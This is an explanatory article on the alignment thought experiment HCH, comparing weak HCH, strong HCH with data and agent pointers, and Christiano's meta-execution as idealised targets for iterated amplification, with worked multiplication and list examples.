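# Weak HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution: which idealised structure should a recursive AI system be measured against?

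## What is HCH, and what can a node do in its original, weak form?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person spends a limited time on a question and can put further questions to copies of themselves, who can consult more copies in the same way, without end. HCH could not be built, but researchers use it as an ideal because some methods for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any one person to check would, if they worked perfectly, produce a system that answers as HCH would. Arguments about whether such a system would be safe or useful therefore tend to become arguments about HCH. HCH has several versions, which differ in what one copy may pass to another, and a practical system can be close to one version and far from another.

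The definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post by an alignment researcher that first appeared in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. Whatever question he types in, the machine returns exactly the answer that Hugh himself would have given to it, if Hugh had had the machine to help him. So Hugh is in effect consulting a perfect copy of Hugh, and that copy can consult another. Write H for the person, and call one instance of H at work on one question a node. Then the definition fits on a line:

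HCH(Q) = the answer H gives to Q when H can put questions to HCH.

Christiano offered this definition to make precise the idea of "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude about a question if they could think it through as far as they liked. He wrote that it had plenty of problems, but that he knew of no better definition that was equally precise.

A precursor to the idea appears in his essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, hosted on the website Arbital. The essay starts from the observation that the answer to one question usually depends on the answers to many others. The length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew, and the crew's competence depends on that of each member. He imagined spending a few days on a question with ordinary tools (programs, experiments, friends) and an oracle J that immediately answers any other question. Rᴶ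 denotes the answers he would reach this way. Since he can check and combine J's answers, Rᴶ should be at least as good as J. If the two agree on every question, further reflection changes nothing, and J gives what he called his considered judgment. HCH is the same condition with a copy of the person in place of the oracle.

The quality of the answers depends on the person. Christiano's example was a four-year-old, who would play terrible chess even with access to their own considered judgment, because they would not know what to ask it. He hoped that adults are past some threshold, since an adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?"

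### Why a training scheme needs an ideal

Iterated amplification is the training method most closely tied to HCH. It still appears in work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it among proposals that split hard evaluation problems into pieces people can supervise, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

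*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method for question-answering as two alternating steps. In the first step, amplification, H takes a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and gets an answer to it from a copy of the current model X. H does this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. Amplifyᴴ(X) stands for the whole team, H plus the copies of X. In the second step, distillation, X learns to predict the team's final answers directly, without the work in between. The cycle then repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H gets no help, and X can learn only the simple answers that H manages alone. Once X can supply those, H can answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns these in turn, with the team staying a little ahead of X.

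Iterated amplification has no outside standard for X to meet, such as winning or losing a game of Go. Christiano and colleagues explain that the objective is implicit in the way H coordinates the copies of X. We can still work out where the process would end if every training step succeeded completely. If the successive models are M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, and M₀ is useless, then M₁ imitates H working alone. M₂ imitates H consulting copies of M₁, which is equivalent to H consulting people who work alone. M₃ adds another layer. After n rounds, the model gives the answers of a tree of people n levels deep, and if each person asks k questions, the bottom level alone holds kⁿ⁻¹ people. As n grows without limit, the tree becomes HCH.

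In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) based his assessment of the method on this limit. He wrote Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M. If M learns to imitate Amp(M), the limit is HCH, a fixed point of Amp, meaning a model that amplification leaves unchanged. Whether the training objective is good therefore depends on whether HCH is aligned with the person in it, and whether the trained system could do useful work depends on which problems HCH can solve. Hubinger noted that reaching the limit would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

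The comparison concerns only answers, so it is not a fault if a trained model contains no tree. Training discards the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained model might solve a task quite differently from the way H broke it down. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, likewise says that training never produces an agent whose thinking resembles HCH. The closest resemblance occurs during amplification, when copies of the model briefly work as a team.

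Christiano's original post also defined some relatives of HCH that one could actually build. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ". He warned that this is entirely different from P's prediction of HCH, though the two sound alike. One can train HCHᴾ by having H consult the current predictor, recording what H then says, and training P on the record. Training P to predict HCH itself would require examples of what HCH says, which nobody has. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, gives this reason for the related case of reinforcement learning, where conventional training isn't possible because no one can supply feedback on the scores that HCH would assign.

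Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general. A plausible reason is that errors spread through the recursion. When P gets an answer wrong, the human one level up builds on it, and P then learns to predict what that misled human says. A predictor of HCH itself would instead target a tree in which every copy of H is perfect.

Christiano defined two more variants. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that a human would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. The market version uses a market's forecast of what a human would say after consulting the market. The prediction, reinforcement learning and market versions can't be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside them. Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learning version could probably match its learner, but that the other two probably couldn't match their predictor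 or traders. He also thought that the more cautious H is about using the answers that come back, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect what H cares about.

### Three ways to measure a system against HCH

Suppose a city asks a trained system whether to build a bridge, and a critic complains that the system falls short of HCH. The complaint could mean several things. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* sorts the uses of the idea into three perspectives, each with its own questions.

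HCH can be treated as a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to define precisely what people vaguely mean by enlightened judgment. Shimi would test it like a definition in philosophy, by asking whether it is simple and whether it fits intuition in the clear cases. Intuitively, an enlightened judgment about a question is an answer to that question. Shimi applied to HCH an argument that Joe Collman had made about debate, another oversight method. On this argument, an H who cares above all about doing good might ignore a question about bridges and send back something more important, such as a cure for a cancer. If so, HCH made of admirable people would be a poor model of enlightened judgment about bridges. A critic who treats HCH as this kind of abstraction is complaining that the system's advice differs from what H would think on full reflection.

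HCH can also be an intermediate alignment scheme. Shimi contrasted HCH in this role with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew all the facts and had thought everything over. That proposal specifies a goal but not how to build a system that achieves it, whereas HCH gives builders a structure to approximate as closely as they can. This view assumes that HCH is good, which leaves open how well a real system can approximate it and what resources that would take. The critic of the bridge system would then be objecting that the system approximates HCH poorly or needs too many resources to do so.

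One can also treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, and ask which problems it can and cannot solve, and in how many steps. Nobody can specify the human formally, so Shimi's approach is to replace H with a Turing machine or an oracle with stated properties, and prove things about that. A critic who takes this view would be claiming that the system cannot answer some questions because of how its parts communicate, however clever each part is.

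These complaints are independent. A system could imitate HCH almost perfectly and still give bad advice because HCH does. It could also fail on a problem that HCH would easily solve, because it was poorly trained. Shimi used "HCH" for both the weak and strong versions, since the questions are the same for both, but acknowledged that the answers may differ. Choosing between the versions depends on those answers, so each version needs an exact definition.

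### Weak HCH

Christiano's 2016 definition of HCH is now called weak HCH to distinguish it from a later extension, strong HCH, which Christiano himself came to call simply HCH. In weak HCH, a node starts when H receives a question as text, and H has a limited time to answer it. During that time, H may send new questions, each to a fresh node that follows the same procedure and returns one answer. H can read each answer before deciding what to ask next. Before the time runs out, H sends one answer to whoever asked the original question, and the node ends.

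H does not know what question its parent was answering, or why its own question was asked, unless the text of its question explains this. Two nodes with the same parent cannot communicate. H also cannot ask a node to clarify its answer, because nothing else of that node remains. If H sends the same question again, a new copy of H starts from scratch. As a commenter called Vaniver pointed out under Christiano's post, a tree working on a long mathematical proof might therefore prove the same lemma thousands of times on different branches.

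The definition leaves open who H is and how long H gets, so weak HCH is a family of processes with two settings, as another commenter, Rafael Harth, noted. The definition also requires H's clock to stop while a subquestion is being answered. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can solve problems by splitting them up, explains why in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. If subquestions took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the time given to the person at the top, and there would be little point in having a tree. Stopping the clock is awkward with real people because they can go on thinking while they wait. Ought's preferred remedy was to have a different worker take over after each answer arrives, with only the written notes to go on.

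Ought illustrates the process with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The node at the top can ask for 300 × 5019 and get back 1,505,700. It can ask for 51 × 5019 and get back 255,969. It adds the two and returns 1,761,669. Each of the lower nodes may split its own question further. If H is comfortable only with single-digit multiplication, adding and appending zeros, the complete tree could look like this:

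| Question received | Questions sent | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 | 1,761,669 |
| 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 |
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |
| 51 × 5019 | 50 × 5019 | 255,969 |
| 50 × 5019 | 5 × 5019 | 250,950 |
| 5 × 5019 | none | 25,095 |

The node that works out 5 × 5019 does not know that 351 is involved. If the top node doubts the figure 1,505,700, it cannot write back "Are you sure?", because the node that answered is gone. It has to send a new, self-contained question, such as "Is 300 × 5019 equal to 1,505,700?", and a new node will check this without knowing how the old one got its answer. The loss is trivial for arithmetic, since the question holds everything a person needs, but it is bigger when the useful part of someone's work is what they noticed along the way.

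### Budgets, chains and trees

The multiplication takes six nodes, but HCH in general has no upper limit on their number, which makes it useless as a plan for a real system. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work should be enough. This requires a rule for what happens when the number of calls to H is finite, and Ought uses a budget. The top node starts with a total number of calls. Whenever H sends a question, H also decides how much of the remaining budget that question may use. The answer comes back with the number of calls the lower nodes used, and H deducts that number from the budget.

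If the top node in the example has a budget of six calls, including its own, it can give two to 300 × 5019 and three to 51 × 5019, which is exactly enough for the tree above. If the first of these nodes had multiplied without help, it would have returned one call unused. A node whose budget covers only its own call must answer as best it can or say that it can't. In unlimited HCH, the budget grows without bound.

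A budget alone does not make a tree, though. There is a simpler way to spend n calls to H, which Ought calls iteration. Everyone works on the same question, one person after another, and each gets the partial answer that the last one left. With three calls the formula is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where x is the task, the number tells H how many calls remain, and "init" is the blank page from which the first worker starts. Ought imagined workers with 15 minutes each. A hundred of them make up 25 hours of thought, on the condition that everything worth keeping fits into notes which the next worker can read, improve and pass on in a quarter of an hour. In the recursive scheme, by contrast, H reads only the answers to H's own questions. In the table above, the top node never sees that 5 × 5019 came into it.

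H can use weak HCH to imitate iteration, in which a line of people work on a task one after another. A node asks just one question, of the form "Here is the task and here are my notes, please carry on", and returns the answer. In his essay on considered judgment, Christiano used this method for long computations. A node advances the computation by one step, then asks for the result of the computation from there.

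Weak and strong HCH both branch, but they differ in what can pass along the branches. Some online discussions mistakenly describe weak HCH as a single chain in which each person consults one successor, and reserve branching for strong HCH. Christiano's phrasing, in which Hugh consults a copy of Hugh who consults a copy of Hugh, may encourage this reading, but the definition doesn't limit Hugh to one question. Zhu pictures weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. Vaniver's mathematician finds that a conjecture would follow from lemmas A, B and C, and asks about each one separately. The structure would be a chain only if the amplification step limited H to asking one question of one copy of the model.

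### Questions that go in circles

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same, and so will the next. Vaniver agreed that if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. This does not happen if Hugh answers what he can and splits up only what is too complicated. Hugh could also write into each question how far the splitting has gone, or report back that he made no progress.

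Kennaway objected that if every question has to be smaller than the last, the tree only gives the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. This is true if Hugh has unlimited time and patience. But each Hugh in the tree has, say, an hour, and the tree can give an answer that he might not reach alone in a lifetime. Whether the tree matches a single Hugh with unlimited time depends on how much of his thinking can be split into hour-long pieces.

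Another commenter, cousin_it, raised a harder problem. The definition describes HCH as a fixed point, and an equation of that kind can have many solutions. One of them might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano had considered this case in the earlier essay, where he called the answer a virus. He capped questions and answers there at one gigabyte each, so there are finitely many of them. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one J (possibly one that answers partly at random) for which J and Rᴶ agree, but there may be more than one.

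Uniqueness fails if, on some question, H always asks the machine that same question and repeats its answer, because any answer is then consistent. In Christiano's chess example, H can find out whether White wins from a position by asking about each position that White can move to, and so on down to checkmate, where the answer is obvious. If H forgets that a game can return to an earlier position, the questions run in a loop, and a drawn position could be given any value.

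In his reply to cousin_it, Christiano conceded that if the questions are not well-founded, HCH has no unique definition even for a fixed H, and anyone who fears a bad solution has to rule it out. Questions are well-founded if every path of questions and subquestions stops after finitely many steps. HCH is then unique, because H answers the last questions without help, those answers determine what the nodes above them say, and so on to the top. A finite call budget makes every path stop, because the budget shrinks with every step down, so only the infinite ideal can have more than one solution.

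cousin_it also asked whether an approximation would end up at the right fixed point, and this the budget does not settle, because a trained model has no budget built into it. The idealised sequence M₀, M₁, M₂ from above gives a partial answer. If a question needs a tree four levels deep, then M₄ answers it as HCH would and later models agree. For the circular question, M₀ gives some arbitrary answer and every later model copies it, so the outcome is an accident of where training began. Real training is messier than this sequence, since each imitation is imperfect and the rounds overlap. In his essay Christiano leaned towards optimism about the virus case, because H answers some questions directly and can scrutinise each step in great detail. He added that if scrutiny turned out not to be enough, the remedy would be to keep to well-founded questions.

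### Ten levels, ten questions, one day

cousin_it asked Christiano about the hardest problem a finite tree of this kind could solve. In the example, each person has one day and can send ten questions to the next level, and there are ten levels in all.

The levels hold 1, 10, 100 people and so on up to 10⁹, for a total of 1,111,111,111 nodes. If each person works for a day, this comes to about 1.11 billion person-days, or 3 million person-years. Nine tenths of the people are on the bottom level and have nobody below them to ask.

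Christiano answered that it depends on the human, but he put such a tree's ability at roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity". He granted that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not reply in that thread.

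The objection is based on a real weakness of weak HCH. Results can accumulate, because H can copy one answer into the next question, but skill can't accumulate in the same way. Each node has only one day, and begins with what H knew at the start plus the text of one question, which must be short enough to leave time for work after reading it. If one branch of the tree invents calculus, another branch can receive a summary, but must learn the subject from that summary and use it within the day. This limit applies even though the tree does three million years of work in total, which sounds like far more than physics needed.

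Zhu's guide argues that weak HCH can emulate one person thinking for a long time, hence a team of such people, hence teams of teams, up to the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States. Later, Zhu considers an H who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket, and judges that this sounds difficult for weak HCH. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that a relay of people with notes can stand in for one person thinking for years, and that assumption looks doubtful in the rocket case.

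Christiano's guess about general relativity also assumed a model strengthened by pointers, which are short tokens that a node can pass on without reading everything they stand for. Weak HCH, as he defined it, has no pointers, so his guess was not about that version.

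## What does strong HCH add to asking questions, and why do accounts of it differ?

The pointers behind Christiano's guess come in two kinds. A data pointer refers to something a node could read, such as a list or a book, and an agent pointer refers to another node that the first could consult. Weak HCH can have either kind without the other. Authors have used "strong HCH" for different combinations, so it helps to add them one at a time.

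### Data pointers

Some simple jobs can't start in weak HCH, because a node gets its whole task as the text of one question. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million elements, where there is no way to get the list to the first person. Suppose the elements are numbers and the job is only to find the largest. At one number per second, H would need more than eleven days to read the list, but Ought allows 15 minutes, which is enough for 900 numbers. Splitting the job doesn't help, because H would have to receive all million numbers and then write out half a million of them to hand half the list to another node.

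The obstacle here is message size. Weak HCH can handle a list of any length if a short rule generates it. For example, if the list is the last four digits of each of the first million square numbers, the top node can ask one node about the first 500,000 entries and another about the rest, because each question needs to include only the rule and a range. Weak HCH fails on lists that have no short description, such as a million house prices.

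Ought's remedy is to let messages contain pointers. H puts square brackets around part of a question, and the next node sees a numbered token in place of that part. If H writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next node sees "What is #1 × #2?". It can open #2 and read 5019. It can also pass #1 on unopened, for instance by asking another node whether #1 equals 1. The text behind a pointer may contain more pointers, so a short message can refer to an object of any size. In another example, H has to summarise a novel that arrives as #1. Opening #1 shows the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. H can read through the book by opening each pointer in turn, or send any part of it to another node.

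Now let the million numbers arrive as a pointer. If H opens a pointer to a list of several numbers, it shows "a list with first half #2 and second half #3". If the list has only one number, H sees that number. Every node gets the question "What is the largest number in this list?" with a pointer to its own list, and does the following:

1. Open the pointer.
2. If it shows a single number, return that number.
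3. Otherwise, ask the same question about each half, compare the two answers and return the larger.

No H compares more than two numbers. Each comparison eliminates one number, so reducing a million numbers to one takes 999,999 comparisons. Splitting a million numbers into single ones takes 20 halvings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the comparing nodes form a tree about 20 levels deep. Another million nodes at the ends of its branches only read off a number, which brings the total to 1,999,999 nodes.

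The tree's depth depends on how the list is arranged. If each pointer showed one number and a pointer to the rest, as in the novel example, a node would naturally ask for the largest number in the rest and compare it with its own. This also takes 999,999 comparisons, but the tree becomes a chain of a million nodes. Unlimited HCH can handle either arrangement. In the idealised training sequence, where the nth model answers like a tree n levels deep, the halved list needs 21 rounds and the chain needs a million.

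Sorting requires pointers in the answers as well, because the sorted list is as long as the original. A node can ask for each half in sorted order, receive pointers to two sorted lists, and ask another node to merge them. The merging node compares the first elements of the two lists and returns something like "a list that starts with #4 and continues with #5", where #5 points to the result of merging the remaining elements. No node ever sees the whole list, and the original pointer still refers to the unsorted list.

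These examples already define a version of HCH between weak and strong. Each node still asks one question and receives one answer, but the messages can contain data pointers. Ought argues that this is enough, in theory, to run any computer program. However, a node still can't go back to someone it has already consulted.

### Agent pointers

Asking a question in weak HCH both creates a new node and gives it its task. Ought separates these two steps in a feature it calls internal dialog, which it credits to Christiano's post on strong HCH. (It credits data pointers to a different proposal of his, called annotated functional programming.) H first asks for a new agent and gets a pointer, @1, to an agent that has received no messages. When H sends a message to @1, H gets a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange.

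In Ought's example, H asks @1 for the size of a football field and learns the area of an American one. H then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?" The agent at @2 understands because it remembers the first question, and its reply comes with a third pointer, @3. All three pointers still work. @1 still points to the agent as it was before the football question, so "What about a soccer field?" would mean little to it. If H doesn't like where the conversation went, H can return to @2 and ask something else, and the agent there won't remember the soccer question. H could ask @2 ten different follow-up questions, and none would affect the replies to the others.

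H can also send an agent pointer to someone else. Ought imagines H telling @1 to let @2 and @3 debate a question and return a list of their arguments. Christiano gave an example that uses both kinds of pointer, a request for the smallest element of a list "according to" a particular agent. Whoever receives this request doesn't need to know what "smallest" means, because they can ask the agent to make each comparison. If the list contains flats for rent, and the agent has learned from a long conversation what a family wants, the same procedure would find the best flat.

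Nodes can also send messages upwards. If a node has to report an area and the question doesn't give a unit, an agent pointer would let it ask its parent which one to use. Ought describes an alternative in which H can request a pointer to the whole computation so far, including the nodes above. H can then have someone else look at the context and work out that square metres would be most useful.

How much an agent remembers depends on what H is. Christiano assumed a digital H, which can be copied at any moment and restarted from that point repeatedly. A person cannot be copied and restarted in this way. Ought relies on written notes here too. Each new message can go to a different worker, who reads the agent's workspace (a running record of its messages, questions and replies) and continues from there.

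### What reusing a subtree saves

An agent pointer gives access to a whole subtree, which is a node together with everything it has consulted. Suppose a node P sends the earlier six-node multiplication, 351 × 5019, to @1 and gets back 1,761,669 and the pointer @2. P then finds that it also needs 651 × 5019, and asks @2. The agent there already has 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700 in its notes, so it adds this to 1,761,669 and replies with 3,267,369 without consulting anyone.

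In weak HCH, P keeps only the number 1,761,669 from the first question. If P asks for 651 × 5019 without context, a new node has to build a new tree, which takes another six nodes by the same method. If P mentions the earlier answer, the new node might notice that only 300 × 5019 is missing, but it would have to get this worked out again, which makes three nodes. P can't supply the missing number because P never saw it.

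P can also ask @2 how it arrived at its answer, which is impossible in weak HCH. @2 can report the two partial products, and P can ask a new node to check them, since @2 might repeat its own mistake.

The savings grow with the amount of work in the subtree. For example, an agent might go through a 400-page inspection report using 40 helper nodes that read ten pages each, and keep a pointer to every helper. If P later asks about a crack described on page 212, the agent can pass the question to the helper that read that page, so the follow-up takes two nodes instead of the original 41. With data pointers alone, P would have to ask a new node, which would have to search the report again unless the first answer said where to look.

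Agent pointers also reduce the work lost when an agent runs out of budget. In Christiano's implementation, opening an object and sending a message both use up budget, and an agent with none left can reply with an error message explaining why it needs more. If nodes can ask each other only one question, P has to start again with a larger budget. With an agent pointer, P can give the same agent more budget and tell it to continue.

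However, an agent pointer only helps the nodes that have it. In Vaniver's example, a tree proves the same lemma thousands of times. If a node high in the tree foresees that many branches will need the lemma, it could have one agent prove it and give each branch a pointer to that agent, so they can ask about details of the proof. If the branches discover separately that they need the lemma, each will still start its own proof.

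Caching can prevent some of this duplication. In Ought's description, the system stores every response that H gives and reuses it when the same input comes up again. This works in weak HCH too, and would have helped with 651 × 5019 if the new node had asked for 300 × 5019 in the same words as before. Caching is more powerful with data pointers, because an action that H chose without opening #1 can be reused whatever #1 contains. In the search for the largest number, every node's first move is to open its pointer, so H would have to make that decision only once for all 1,999,999 nodes. Ought leaves caching out of its comparison because caching reduces the number of calls to H but doesn't change what the system could do with unlimited calls.

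### Where the accounts disagree

Others describe the core of strong HCH much as Ought does. One answer in an online discussion of recursive approaches to alignment defines strong HCH as weak HCH plus dialogues with subagents, and messages that can include pointers to other agents. A commenter on another of Christiano's posts explains that a subagent no longer disappears after one consultation, so the human can remember the ID of a subtree and consult it again later. The commenter thought this change might leave the human with nothing useful to do.

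The comment leaves open what happens when two nodes share an ID. Suppose X and Y can both consult a subtree that is planning a building project, and X tells it that the deadline has moved from June to May. If the ID stands for a lasting subtree that remembers whatever anyone tells it, the next answer Y gets will reflect the new deadline, and Y may not know why the plan has changed. In Ought's version, X and Y would both have a pointer @2. X's message produces a new pointer, @3, which only X has, so Y is still talking to an agent working to the June deadline. For Y to hear about the change, X has to report it to their parent and the parent has to tell Y, unless one of them passes on @3.

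In Zhu's FAQ, nodes can "communicate with each other directly" and can read from and write to a shared external memory. Zhu used this to explain how people who don't know calculus might still design a rocket. The memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the people would act as workers for a larger thinking system, like ants in a colony. Zhu admitted to some confusion about the details. Taken literally, the FAQ's description conflicts with Ought's, because X can write the new deadline into the memory and Y can read it there without involving their parent. Christiano endorsed the FAQ, but that doesn't settle which description is right, since Zhu reported that Christiano might have expressed many small points differently.

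Zhu can be read more loosely, so that the two accounts agree. "Writing" could mean creating a new message, and the "shared memory" could be the collection of all these messages, each available to anyone with a pointer to it. The rocket designers could then pass around a pointer to a calculus textbook. A node that adds a chapter would return a pointer to a new edition, and the old edition would still exist. If two branches each added a chapter to the same edition, someone would have to merge the two new editions. Knowledge could accumulate this way without anything being overwritten. Each worker would still have to learn from the book in the time available, but could choose to open only the pages that matter for the job.

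Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares how hard a problem various oversight methods could solve. It defines weak and strong HCH differently, by the format of their messages. In weak HCH, questions and answers are finite strings of ordinary language, short enough for H to handle. In strong HCH, they can include pointers to any amount of text, which can itself contain pointers. This definition includes no follow-up messages or pointers to agents, so what the post calls strong HCH is the intermediate version described above, with one-shot questions and data pointers.

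Christiano seems to have used "strong HCH" to mean the conversation with agents, which Hubinger's definition leaves out. He summarised meta-execution, his design that combines all these parts, as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". Indirection means that nodes work out what an agent facing the task should do, instead of doing the task themselves. Data pointers come from annotated functional programming, so he would be counting them twice if strong HCH already included them.

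Each half can do much of what the other does, which may be one reason why authors have not always distinguished them. For example, an agent can store data. H can tell a new agent to remember the number 17 and that @5 has the rest of the list. H then keeps the pointer to the new agent. Anyone with this pointer can ask for the number or for the rest, and a million such agents make up a list of a million numbers. H still has to receive the list in this form, because H cannot handle a million numbers as plain text.

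Conversely, data pointers can replace follow-up messages if every node attaches its notes to its answer. A node could reply "1,761,669, and my working is in #7", and P could ask a new node for 651 × 5019 with #7 attached. With Ought's human workers, this is almost the same as a follow-up message, since in both cases a different person picks up a written record. The difference is bigger with a digital H, because a saved copy also keeps what H had in mind but didn't write down. The method also relies on each node realising that its notes may be useful later.

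### Why nothing changes once it exists

The choice between Ought's version and a literal reading of Zhu's depends on whether one node may change something that another is using. Christiano's answer was that messages and agents should both be immutable, meaning that an operation can produce a new version but never changes the old one. For example, a request to sort a list returns a pointer to a second, sorted list. After H asks an agent a question, H can talk to either of two agents, one that remembers the exchange and one that does not.

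H needs a rule that works without any knowledge of the rest of the tree. Ought states it as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." H can follow this rule knowing only the question, because H affects others only through the reply.

Suppose instead that nodes could change existing data, and that a hospital keeps a list of waiting patients in order of arrival. One node, asked to sort the patients by age, rearranges the list itself. Elsewhere in the tree, another node opens a pointer to the same list and assumes that the first person on it has waited longest. Both nodes acted sensibly, but the second one's answer is wrong. To prevent this, the H in the first node would have to know who else uses the list and what they assume about it. If the list is immutable, the first node has to make a new list, and the second node's pointer still leads to the patients in order of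 arrival.

Christiano argued that any program that changes its own memory depends on conventions about how its parts will use each object, and that these conventions differ from one program to the next. A programmer can choose suitable conventions for a particular program, but H has to handle every task, so its conventions would have to be built in from the start and suit all of those tasks. A system whose nodes only send messages needs only some idea of what makes an answer accurate or helpful, which people already have. Christiano knew of no other model of computation with a comparably simple rule, though he was curious to hear of one.

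His argument is about simplicity and doesn't show that a shared, writable memory must fail. Offices manage with shared files because people have conventions about who may edit what. But in HCH, every H would have to know and follow such conventions, and anyone arguing that the system is safe would have to show that the conventions work. Zhu's brief description doesn't include any.

Immutability can't extend outside the tree, because H can return to an earlier state of an agent but not of a real user who has already read a message. Ought suggests using a special pointer, &1, that no node can copy, so a node that passes it on loses it. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the user's reply comes with a new one, &2. This prevents two nodes from talking to the user at the same time without knowing about each other.

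Separately from follow-up messages, Ought also considers letting H edit work in progress. Normally a node's workspace only gets longer, but with edits H could overwrite parts of it. In one example, H wants to know how many dimes would fill a bathtub, and has stored the volume of a dime in one place and a list of five approaches in another. H then tries each approach and saves the results over the volume of the dime. A person who had worked on the problem throughout might remember the volume, but a new worker who sees only the current workspace would not know it.

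Workspaces can also stay open after returning an answer, which Ought calls persistence. The answer to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" could start as "I don't know" and improve as workers come back to it. Each time the answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as out of date, so that someone will revise it too. This is meant to make mistakes repairable, since otherwise one bad reply near the top can spoil the final answer. But no H sees more than one workspace, so an algorithm has to decide which one to work on next. Changes still pass between parent and child through their questions and answers, and no node can directly alter a distant part of the tree.

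### Which version "HCH" refers to

Authors also differ in which version they mean by "HCH" alone. Zhu's FAQ warns that most people take "HCH" to mean weak HCH, rather than following Christiano's later usage. But the person who gave the short definition in the online discussion wrote that "HCH" had basically always referred to strong HCH and that people rarely discussed weak HCH. Ought uses "HCH" for recursion with an unlimited number of calls, before it introduces pointers, so it means weak HCH there.

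This can change the meaning of a sentence that looks precise. In a LessWrong comment, Donovan considered what "HCH + annotated functional programming" would be without indirection. Donovan's best guess was that the tree would start with the specific question someone wants answered, not with a question about what an agent should do next. If "HCH" means weak HCH here, nodes ask one-shot questions with data pointers. If it has Christiano's later meaning, they can also return to earlier conversations and pass them on.

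It is clearest to use "strong HCH" for the version with repeated consultation and agent pointers, and to mention data pointers separately. This usage fits both Ought's account and Christiano's formula. The table compares the versions on this basis and lists the differing uses of the name in separate rows.

| Version | Can pass on data unread | Can consult a subtree again | Can pass on a pointer to an agent | Can change existing data | Uses indirection |
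|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weak HCH with data pointers ("strong HCH" in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Strong HCH | Only by storing it in agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strong HCH with data pointers (Ought's two kinds of pointer together) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Strong HCH" in the comment about subtree IDs | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |
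| "Strong HCH" in Zhu's FAQ, taken literally | Yes, through shared memory | Not specified | Not specified, but nodes communicate directly | Yes | No |
| Meta-execution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

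## How does meta-execution work?

Meta-execution differs from strong HCH with data pointers only by a level of indirection. If someone asks strong HCH for 351 × 5019, the top node receives that question. In meta-execution, the top node is asked what an agent should do next, given what has just happened to it. The multiplication question is behind a pointer, so the top node can decide how to handle it before reading it, or without ever reading all of it.

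Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to combine copies of an agent A, which competently pursues some values, into an agent that is more powerful and more robust but has the same values. Someone can run the procedure, with a person in the role of A if necessary. It could also serve as a reference structure, because we can compare a trained system with what the procedure would produce given unlimited calls and perfect training. A developer can use the procedure without making any claim about that idealised version.

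Of the three parts of his formula, strong HCH is already familiar, which leaves annotated functional programming and indirection to explain.

### Templates with slots

Annotated functional programming applies functional programming, a style in which all data is immutable, to messages in ordinary language. A message is a template with slots, such as "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2", and each slot holds a pointer to another message or to an agent. A reader learns from the words how the contents of the slots fit together, as they would from type declarations and function names in a conventional program.

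A slot can also hold a description of something nobody has worked out yet. In *dwimmer*, an earlier program for answering questions in this way, Christiano gives the example of a user who wants the sum of the squares of the entries in "the list with first element 7 and second element [the length of "hello"]". A node can pass the second entry on as it stands, or ask another node for its value, which is 5. The sum is 49 + 25 = 74.

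Christiano noted that this model of computation closely resembles the programming language Lisp. The big difference is that a Lisp interpreter evaluates expressions by fixed rules, whereas H reads each template and judges what reply would be accurate and helpful.

### The opening question and the four operations

Every run starts with the same template: "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The colours are Christiano's labels for the pointers. The state is what the agent carries over from earlier, such as a record of the conversation so far, and the input is what has just arrived.

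The system creates a node and gives it this message. The node sees the text of the message and the two pointers, and nothing else. It then chooses one of four operations, sees the result and chooses again:

- look at a message by following a pointer to it;
- spawn a new agent and get a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply to whoever started this node, which ends the node's work.

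Any agent that receives a message has the same four operations. The top node differs only in how the system uses its reply, which specifies what the whole system does next.

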